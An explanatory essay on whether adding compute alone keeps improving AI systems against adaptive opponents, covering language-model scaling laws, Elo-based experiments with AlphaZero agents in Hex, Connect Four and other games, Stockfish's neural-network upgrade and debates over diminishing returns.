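# Does scaling compute alone keep improving AI against well-defended, adaptive opponents?

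## What scaling compute means, and what makes an opponent adaptive

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it more of the inputs it already uses, such as a larger model, more training data or more processor time. **Compute** is the calculation itself, which researchers count in arithmetic operations, processor hours, tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) or positions that a game program examines. Extra compute has reliably improved AI systems on tests with fixed questions. But many uses of AI involve a second party, such as a rival player, the defenders of a computer network or an army with its own engineers. Whether extra compute helps there depends on what the second party does and on what counts as help.

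### Training compute and inference compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. **Training compute** is the calculation developers do once to build the model. They can increase it by using a larger model, more examples or a longer run. **Inference compute** is the calculation the finished model does each time it is used. *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists several ways to increase it. The model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, produce many answers from which a user or a program picks one, or search through a tree of possible continuations. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, since a small model given a long time to work can match a large one that answers at once.

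Training ends before a contest starts, and an opponent may have months to study the trained system. Inference happens during the contest, so the system can use extra compute on the specific position or attack it faces.

### Compute alone and qualitative upgrades

Chess is the clearest example of adding compute and nothing else. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) explains that a chess program does roughly two things. It searches through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and it evaluates each position by giving it a number for how promising it is. Deeper search takes much more compute because the possibilities multiply. If each side always had ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) would mean searching 10^4 = 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead would mean 10^6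 = 1,000,000, a hundred times as many.

**Compute alone** means adding compute without changing the method, the design or the kind of information used. In chess, this means giving the same program more time or a faster processor, so that it searches more positions with the same rule for evaluating them. A **qualitative upgrade** changes the method, the design or the kind of information, for example by replacing the evaluation rule.

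Some cases are borderline. Adding more training text of the same sort counts as scaling compute alone, because a larger training run needs more examples anyway, but adding a new kind of sensor does not. Longer written reasoning is extra inference compute, although introducing written reasoning was an upgrade. CeSIA also distinguishes general improvements to learning algorithms from engineering that builds in human knowledge of one domain, such as handwritten rules. Both are upgrades because they change the method.

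To compare the two kinds of gain one needs a measure of playing strength. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players, is the standard one. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, or 76% of the available points. Only the difference enters the formula. If both players gain 200 points, each can still expect half.

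The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, have measured the gains from both added compute and an upgrade to the program. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results, reports a 1,000-game match between two copies of the same version, one with eight times the thinking time. That copy won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, which corresponds to a lead of about 218 Elo points. The upgrade came in August 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions in place of a rule that experts had written by hand, and left the search unchanged. With equal time for both sides, the network gained about 93 points over 60,000 games and 89 points in a second test of 40,000, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a later page of documentation, says the old rule was about 250 points weaker by the time the developers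 deleted it in August 2023. According to the same page, the program plays better with the network even though it typically searches about half as many positions per second.

Training the network did require compute, since it used evaluations of millions of positions. The network is still an upgrade because it evaluates positions in a different way.

Elo gaps from different tests are not directly comparable. In the Stockfish results, version 17 leads version 14 by 164 points when games start from one collection of openings and by 72 when they start from another, at the same time limit. The developers therefore also estimate how much extra time version 14 needs to match version 17. It needs about six times as much in short games and about sixteen times as much in longer ones, though the raw results listed for the longer games stop at eight times, with version 14 still behind. For this pair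 of programs, then, extra time was a poorer substitute for better design in the longer games.

Over a longer span, better software can substitute for a very large amount of computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 home computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, calculated 200 million positions per second.

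### Fixed tests and opponents

The problems on a fixed test stay the same as a system improves, so their difficulty doesn't change, and a system that solves more of them gets a higher score. The difficulty of beating an opponent can change, and how it changes depends on the kind of opponent.

A machine that tries a billion codes per second would take about 3,200 years to run through all 10^20 codes for a lock with a twenty-digit code. With ten times the compute, it would take 320. The owner does nothing in the meantime, so this is a *static but well-defended* opponent, in effect a very hard fixed test. More compute does help the attacker, and enough would eventually open the lock, but for any practical purpose it stays shut.

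Now suppose the owner adds one digit each time the attacker's machine becomes ten times faster. The search takes 3,200 years again. This owner is *scaling their own resources*. Adding a digit takes the owner almost no effort, but the attacker then needs ten times as much compute to finish the search in the same time.

A third owner reads the log, notices a long run of wrong codes and sets the lock to freeze after ten failures, so the machine's speed no longer matters. This owner is an **adaptive opponent**, one that observes what the other side is using against it and changes its behaviour in response. The owner who added digits on a schedule did not have to observe anything. Real opponents often strengthen their defences both on a schedule and in response to what they observe.

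An opponent who loses to a certain opening, studies the game and prepares something different has adapted in this sense, because they have changed their procedure for choosing moves. A chess program replies to every move but uses the same procedure in the next game, so it has not adapted.

In an example from outside games, *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how Russian forces in Ukraine jammed the radio signals that Ukrainian operators used to steer their drones. Ukrainian forces reportedly adapted with a qualitative upgrade called "pixel-lock". While the drone is still outside the range of the jamming, the operator hands control to an onboard image model, which locks onto the target in the camera picture and steers the drone the rest of the way. The technique dates from the 1970s, when only more expensive weapons had it. Better calculation at the operator's end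 would not have solved the problem, because a jammed link carries no commands.

Both sides in most military contests also have access to compute. A 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, as summarised by the MIT Security Studies Program, divides the effects of AI on war into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Better AI in general does not determine which side of any of these pairs gains.

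### Better, winning more often, or harder to beat

People who ask whether compute "works" against an opponent may be asking whether the system gets better in absolute terms, wins more often, or does better in its worst case.

A hypothetical example distinguishes them. Two rival companies have equally strong programs for a two-player board game. The first company gives its program ten times the compute, which adds 200 Elo points. The second does the same and also gains 200. Meanwhile, a hobbyist has found an odd sequence of moves that the first company's program always misjudges, and the extra search does not reach far enough to expose the mistake.

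| Question | Opponent in the test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better in absolute terms? | Last year's version of the same program | 50% | 76% |
| Wins more often? | The rival's current program | 50% | 50% |
| Better in the worst case? | The hobbyist | 0% | 0% |

Last year's version is a fixed test because nobody is improving it. If the rival had bought nothing, the second row would also read 76% after the change, and the third would still be zero. If the company had instead repaired the one flaw the hobbyist uses, the third row could have risen sharply while the first barely changed. In game theory, a player's exploitability is its weakness against the opponent best suited to beat it, and an average rating does not measure this.

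Some theory supports treating the average and the worst case separately. A 2026 reassessment of the compute debate on Econlib, an economics website, describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which an AI system's knowledge is a set of known points with gaps between them. Scale adds points, so the average gap shrinks and average quality rises, but uneven gaps remain and cause surprising errors. Users also meet wide gaps more often than the average gap size suggests, because a random question is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. An adversary can search for the widest gaps rather than meet them by accident, which makes the average an even poorer guide, although this goes beyond the model as Econlib describes it.

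### Two starting positions

The best-known case for scaling compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use growing amounts of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were constant, in which case building in expert knowledge is almost the only way to make progress. This helps at first, but the gains level off while compute keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra compute overtakes it. Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

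Two of those four are contests, so the essay offers some evidence that compute helps on more than fixed tests. A world champion is a capable opponent who prepares and adapts, but he cannot make himself search ten times faster. Sutton also compares kinds of method over decades, and the winners were not just older programs given more compute. Deep Blue had special hardware and software for massive search, and the Go programs learned by playing against themselves. Even if Sutton is right, a program whose method stays the same could stop winning, even with more compute.

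CeSIA, following the writer Gwern Branwen, uses the term "strong scaling hypothesis" for the claim that current model designs, with more compute and data, will be enough to produce AI that transforms society. This is the claim closest to compute alone. In the weak version, scale is still the main driver, but targeted design improvements are also necessary. Both versions are about general capability, and neither specifies an opponent.

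The contrary view is that adding compute stops bringing improvement against a defender who can respond. Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, argue that armed forces hurrying to deploy ever more powerful models are in "the wrong race". They think success depends on turning data into working systems while degrading the enemy's ability to do the same, and an enemy can attack every step, including the data, the training and the model in use. They add that good data about warfare are scarce, and more processors do not fix that. They also point out that in the spring of 2026 smaller specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Mythos, a large model from the AI company Anthropic.

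This evidence is a set of cases, with no controlled comparison. Small models found *some* of the same flaws, which leaves open how many they missed. In the drone example, a change of method succeeded where the signal was the bottleneck, but that doesn't show that compute fails where calculation is the bottleneck. Grossman and Goldman list more computing power among the ways to gain an advantage, along with better data and faster updates. They deny only that having the most advanced model is enough to win.

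## How much capability extra compute buys on fixed tests

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its **loss** is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, measured on text it did not see in training. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Because loss is a score on a fixed test, it is a good baseline for how much compute improves a model when there is no opponent.

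### The power law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

loss = A · C^(−a)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant and *a* is about 0.05. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a **scaling law**, and this one is a power law. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, as long as developers chose the best model size for each amount of compute.

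With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Each further 11% fall takes ten times as much additional compute as the last. Compute therefore has **diminishing returns**, meaning each added unit lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind published a fit that seems to bring the millionfold figure down to about 90. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla, gives the formula

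loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations. The 1.69 is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, because several different words could reasonably come next, and no model can remove that uncertainty. Only the other two terms shrink. Halving the first of them takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 11.9 times as much text. Multiplied together, that is roughly 90 times the compute.

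The two figures differ because the million is for halving the total loss, while the 90 is for halving only the part above the floor. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives it a predicted loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 of it above the floor. Ninety times the compute would cut that 0.25 to 0.12, lowering the total by 6% to about 1.81. Under this formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, since half of 1.94 is below the floor. The data behind the two figures are largely consistent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a study of training algorithms, reports that a formula without a floor, fitted to the Chinchilla data, also gives an exponent of about 0.05.

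The exponent depends a lot on how researchers fit the curve. In the same study's own training runs, it varied between 0.048 and 0.074 depending on how high a floor the fit allowed. Halving the loss above the floor takes nearly two million times the compute with an exponent of 0.048, compared with about 12,000 times with 0.074. The sum of two power laws fitted those runs better than one, with a steep early phase and a later phase whose exponent was only about 0.03. That would mean returns worsen as models grow, but the largest run used less than a two-hundredth of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, so this result is weak evidence about today's biggest models.

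Forecasts are even less reliable far beyond the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute, and the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats the power law as a local description of the data and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

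### From loss to test scores

Users mostly care whether an answer is right, and loss does not tell them that directly. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive the link in a few steps. Let *L* be the loss above the floor. If the floor itself is negligible, the model produces the correct next token with probability e^(−L). An answer that needs *T* correct tokens in a row then comes out right with probability e^(−L·T). Putting the power law in place of *L* gives

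accuracy = e^(−T·A·C^(−a))

The table applies this to a hypothetical test with 100-token answers, starting from a loss 0.05 above the floor. Each row has 90 times the compute of the row before.

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 90× | 0.025 | 8% |
| 8,100× | 0.0125 | 29% |
| 730,000× | 0.0063 | 54% |
| 66 million× | 0.0031 | 73% |
| 5.9 billion× | 0.0016 | 86% |
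| 530 billion× | 0.0008 | 92% |

The loss halves with each step up in compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, then climbing quickly, then levelling off below 100%. A benchmark can therefore show a sudden jump in ability while the loss falls smoothly.

Near the top of the curve, the error rate is approximately L·T, so halving the errors requires halving the loss. With the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.154 for the loss above the floor, that takes about 90 times the compute. Engineers often measure reliability in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine requires a tenfold cut in errors, which takes 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times the compute. The number of nines therefore rises with the logarithm of compute.

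The derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that a single wrong token ruins the answer. Real models can recover from a mistake, and real tests mix easy questions with hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues cite two studies that found the S shape in actual scores on large collections of test questions, but the three million figure only illustrates what the formula implies.

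If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each step with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles this length, which has no upper limit.

### Whether a developer with less compute catches up

Measuring the same model by percentage score and by task length leads to opposite conclusions about competition between developers. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading company that raises its spending exponentially with a poorer developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so their *effective compute* (raw compute multiplied by these efficiency gains) grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster.

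On any measure with an upper bound, the poorer developer eventually catches up, because the leader nears the bound first and then has almost no room to improve, while the other keeps improving. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat a world champion, as Deep Blue did. The gap usually widens before it closes, though, and the theorem doesn't establish when that will happen.

On a measure without an upper bound, whether the gap between a poorer developer and the leader closes depends on how fast the measure grows with compute. Suppose the poorer developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the leader's a hundredfold. After *t* years, the base-10 logarithms of their compute are *t* and 2*t*, plus the same starting value. A measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, such as the number of nines, therefore gives the leader an ever larger lead. A measure that rises with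 the logarithm of that logarithm gives the leader a fixed lead, because taking the second logarithm turns the 2 to 1 ratio into a constant difference. The gap closes if a measure grows more slowly than this and stays open otherwise. The proof requires the growth to be reasonably regular.

The criterion doesn't cover rewards that depend on rank, as they do in many contests. If a government gives a contract to whichever company has the best model, a tiny lead is enough to win it, and the leader may still have a tiny lead after the scores have almost converged. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot represent this, because each measure takes one developer's compute as its input, whereas a ranking depends on everyone's. The catch-up result also depends on algorithmic progress reaching the poorer developer, which would take longer if companies kept their methods secret.

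### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case about returns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the 2020 exponent implies that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that steeply. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord accepts that each model was perceptibly better than the last, but says one would certainly hope for that after a seventyfold increase. He argues that progress has been impressive per year, despite being poor per unit of compute, because spending rose exponentially.

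An earlier analysis from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expresses similar returns in dollars. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. Extrapolating that trend gives about 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion.

The phrase "diminishing returns" can be misleading here. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that returns to scaling have always diminished. On this view, the phrase should mean that results have fallen below the known power law, which would be a new finding.

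A more substantial reply is that loss is a poor measure of value. In the table above, the score rises from 29% to 54% as loss falls by 0.006, which could make a useless tool useful. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query, which might be worth far more than a thousand $100 queries if it could solve an open research problem in one go. Its author does not know whether such thresholds are common. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, a participant summarises OpenAI's position as a claim that the value of its models grows exponentially along with their cost, and asks for evidence of how value changes with capability.

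Ord had already conceded that real-world impact may grow much faster than quality scores. So he and his critics agree on how loss falls with compute, and disagree at most about how much practical difference a given reduction in loss makes. Revenue and research output would be better evidence on that than any scaling law, but they also depend on many things besides compute.

### Capability, compute and data in late 2026

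Individual benchmarks stop being informative once the best models score close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, with at least four scores for each model, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among models without reasoning training, the rise was 6 points a year.

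If capability rises with the logarithm of compute and compute grows exponentially, capability should rise in a roughly straight line over time. The shape of the trend also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* takes the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete before looking for a change of pace. The same progress looks exponential in hours and roughly linear on a logarithmic scale.

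Ord's essay cites Epoch estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Over the same period, better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends made effective compute grow twelvefold a year. Algorithms contributed roughly 40% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The algorithmic part is hard to measure. Researchers usually express it as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. Calculating the multiplier requires a scaling law, and the proposed laws disagree at high compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that its own fit and earlier ones had similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 operations but diverged strongly above that. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is well into the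 range where the fits diverge.

The multiplier can also depend on model size. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of a growing budget into larger models, whereas the Chinchilla results favoured increasing model size and training text in about equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates what developers gain by switching from the first recipe to the second, and for large budgets the gain approximately follows a power law in compute. A single figure such as "three times a year" does not show how the gain changes with scale.

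Much recent training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested whether the results of this training are as predictable as loss. They trained agents with the same learning algorithm in two single-player game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they paired the agents on identical game levels, counted the higher score as a win and computed Elo ratings from the results. The rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. By the Elo formula, an agent with ten times the compute of another should outscore it on roughly four levels out of five.

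The predictions held for up to a hundred times the compute used in the fit, and the largest run set a new record on Craftax with a score of 54.0%. This is some of the more direct evidence for compute alone, although the team re-tuned settings such as batch size for each budget. Each agent played its own copy of a level, so none faced an opponent. In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with the compute budget, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

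In the February discussion, Ord said that reinforcement learning improves language models only in capabilities whose results a program can check and that companies care enough about to train for. He expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, with a smaller effect in 2026, so Epoch's straight-line trend up to September does not yet contradict his forecast.

Training text may become a tighter limit than compute. Using one of three methods, the Chinchilla study projects that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Another of the methods gives 94 trillion and 1,426 trillion, so the projections are very uncertain at this size.

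According to the formula, running out of text would limit the gains from larger models. With the data fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the last term stays at 0.16 however large the model becomes, so the loss could never fall below 1.85 and about two-thirds of the removable loss would remain. The fit assumes that the model is trained on each piece of text no more than about once. Developers can repeat text or generate more, but the formula does not predict how much that helps.

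### Why the record does not isolate compute

None of these trends compares two frontier models that differ only in compute. The models behind Epoch's 14 points a year had more training compute than their predecessors, but developers also added reinforcement learning, and the models used more inference compute for written reasoning. The difference between 14 points and 6 shows that something about reasoning models mattered a great deal, but not how much came from the new training method and how much from the extra compute that the method made useful.

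Subtracting the algorithmic share of progress does not isolate the contribution of compute. If a new method gives a fourfold saving on a small model and a twentyfold saving on a large one, part of the gain exists only because the developer had both the method and the compute. Assigning 40% of progress to algorithms is valid only if the saving is the same at every model size, and Fogelson and colleagues cite findings that much of it varies with size.

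Scaling-law experiments avoid most of this confusion by holding the method fixed, but they mostly use smaller models, and the language experiments mostly measure loss. DeepMind did the reverse at larger scale, changing the recipe while keeping compute the same. It trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it about four times as much text. It also made a few smaller changes, such as using a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

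## How compute turns into wins when the opponent has compute too

A player's win rate depends on the opponent as well as the player, unlike a language model's loss, which depends on the model and the text. Board games let researchers vary the compute on both sides and measure how often each side wins. One of the most thorough experiments used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two opposite edges wins. Hex has no draws, and researchers can make it harder by enlarging the board.

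### Two hundred Hex players

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, an algorithm from DeepMind. An AlphaZero agent has a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore the more promising continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The agent plays against itself, and the network is trained to predict the moves the search found and the results of the games. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. Training starts from random play and uses no human games.

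Jones kept the algorithm and most settings fixed, so the results come close to measuring the effect of compute alone. He varied network size, from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training length, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 copies of the agents at different stages of training and played them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million in all.

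Jones anchored the ratings by assigning zero to MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. For each amount of training compute, he took the best rating any agent reached. With very little compute, the agents played no better than at random. Above that level, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. It levelled off at zero because the best agents matched MoHex, and no player can do better than perfect play.

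The curve had the same shape on every board, but each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by 7^6, or roughly 120,000. Small boards need so little compute that even perfect play on the 9×9 board took less than three hours of training on one consumer graphics card. Curves fitted to the smaller boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones added boards to the fit.

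Jones also varied the inference compute on the 9×9 board by letting agents search between 1 and 512 positions before each move. At a given rating, ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the inference compute, down to a search of a single position. Within that range, an agent with a tenth of its rival's training compute could therefore keep up by searching about fifteen times as much. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He suggests the two are so close because a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions the agent might meet.

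### The random-draw model

At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute adds about 150 points, which corresponds to a 70% win rate. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and points out that the same result comes from a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. He credits this observation to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

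Suppose the players have C1 and C2 units. Together they draw C1 + C2 numbers from the same distribution, and each of those numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Player 1 holds C1 of them, so its chance of winning is

P = C1 / (C1 + C2)

If an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' total compute, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins 2/3 of games, or 67%, and one with ten times as much wins 10/11, or 91%. The slope fitted to the Hex results is a little steeper and gives 70% and 95%. Jones suggests that each agent may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the agent that picks the better strategy wins. He treats the resemblance between this model and the Hex results as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

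Both the model and the fitted curve depend only on the ratio between the two players' compute. If both players double their compute, the formula becomes 2·C1 / (2·C1 + 2·C2), which still equals C1 / (C1 + C2). Both agents may play much better Hex, but their win rates against each other stay the same.

A player therefore has to maintain the ratio of its compute to its rival's to keep the same win rate. A player with ten times its rival's compute has to add ten units for every unit the rival adds. If both add equal amounts, its advantage shrinks. In the random-draw model, a player with 10 units against 1 wins 91% of games. If each side adds 100 units, the totals are 110 and 101, and the win rate falls to 52%.

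This rule describes agents that all learned in the same way, none of which studied a particular rival to beat it. It also relies on Elo ratings, which are informative only if A usually beats C when A beats B and B beats C. Cycles like rock-paper-scissors break that condition. To check whether such cycles had produced his curve, Jones rated every agent only on its games against one top agent. The ratings were noisier and the slope was 600 points instead of 500, but the curve had the same shape. The check doesn't cover opponents built to find an agent's weaknesses, and such opponents have beaten Go programs far above human level.

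### Other games have other slopes

Two physicists at Goethe University Frankfurt ran a similar experiment on two more games and gave the rule a general form. According to Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, player 1's expected score is

P = C1^α / (C1^α + C2^α)

where α is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. The formula follows from putting a rating that rises with the logarithm of compute into the Elo formula. The random-draw model is the case α = 1. Fogelson and colleagues describe this kind of formula as a lottery in which each player's strength is its number of tickets. Doubling the compute multiplies a player's tickets by 2^α, which is more than two in Hex.

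The games were Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into an upright grid and try to line up four, and Pentago, in which they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Players have at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents with networks of different sizes, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 agents in one game and 714 in the other. Despite the difference between the games, α was 0.55 in both, which is about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

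| Game | α | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute | Compute lead needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 54× |
| Random-draw model | 1 | 67% | 91% | 9× |
| Hex | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 6× |

The gap between the games grows quickly at higher win rates. A 99% score takes about 40 times the opponent's compute in Hex and more than 4,000 times in Connect Four, if the formula holds that far.

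Neumann and Gros do not know why compute helps so much more in Hex. The cause could be the game itself or the networks, since Jones made his deeper as well as wider and they only made theirs wider. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warn that tuning could change the exponent. Results from three games therefore support the dependence on a ratio, but the size of the advantage has to be measured separately for each game.

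When inference compute per move is fixed, a larger network can examine fewer positions because each one takes more calculation. In a separate test on Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained agents of different sizes the same inference compute. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the trend broke down for the largest networks, and it did so sooner when the agents had less compute per move. Training a larger network may therefore help a player little unless inference compute per move grows too.

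### When larger networks play worse

Larger networks can also play worse when every agent searches the same number of positions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds from small pits. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

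The proposed explanation starts with how often each position appears in the training games. In Connect Four and Pentago, every game starts from the same empty board and then branches out, so the most common positions are openings. In Oware and checkers, players keep removing pieces, and many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, so those endings are also among the most common positions.

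Neumann and Gros measured how well the Oware networks predicted the winner and found that the larger ones did better on late positions but worse on early ones. The loss matters more than the gain because a mistake in the opening can decide the game, whereas near the end so few moves are left that a search can find the right one even without a good network. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then got worse at them as training continued, so it seems to have forgotten what it had learned about openings.

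It is less certain why the network forgot only the openings. One possibility is that the value of an opening changes as the agent gets stronger, which makes it easier to forget, while the outcome of a late position is practically settled, so the network trains towards the same answer throughout. This explanation fits the Oware measurements, but removing all the late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers.

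A developer who tests both networks can keep the smaller one, so the extra compute doesn't have to weaken play. But it is wasted until someone changes the training.

### More search against a better method

The Hex agents all used the same method, whereas DeepMind's matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish pitted two different methods against each other. At the time, Stockfish evaluated positions with a rule written by human experts and searched enormous numbers of them, dropping any line of play it could prove was no better than one it had already found. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions and relied on its network to choose them.

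*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports the first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in which each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched about 70 million.

Critics complained that the conditions of the first match had crippled Stockfish. For the rerun, according to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions, up from one gigabyte, as well as tables of solved endgames and three hours per game with 15 extra seconds per move. In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero had won 155 games, lost 6 and drawn 839.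 That is a score of 57%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points.

DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less thinking time than Stockfish. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, AlphaZero examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions and still won the match. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, AlphaZero won 46% of games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

These figures understate AlphaZero's compute. Evaluating a position with a large neural network takes much more calculation than applying a handwritten rule. Both programs ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also used four chips designed for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used. AlphaZero probably performed more arithmetic operations per second. It had also trained for nine hours, with 5,000 of those chips generating its practice games. The matches equalised time, not compute, so they don't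 show that a better method wins with fewer calculations.

A player's method determines which compute it can use. Stockfish, for example, would have been no stronger with four more neural-network chips. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's rating rose more than Stockfish's when both programs had longer to think. A better method can therefore increase the gain from later compute, in addition to any immediate improvement.

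Stockfish's upgrade to a neural network lets us roughly compare a better method with more search. In the match against a copy with an eighth of the thinking time, each tenfold increase in time was worth 241 Elo points. At that rate, the network's initial gain of about 90 points was equivalent to 2.4 times the thinking time, and its later lead of about 250 points over the old rule was equivalent to roughly eleven times. The comparison is approximate because the ratings come from different tests. It also assumes that gains from the network and from extra thinking time last equally long, but Stockfish's code is free, so a rival can copy the network for much less than eleven times the hardware would cost.

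### Dividing the credit for progress in chess and Go

Thompson and colleagues tried to separate compute from other causes of progress over several decades. They collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs since 1990, then fitted a straight line relating rating to the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in compute explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

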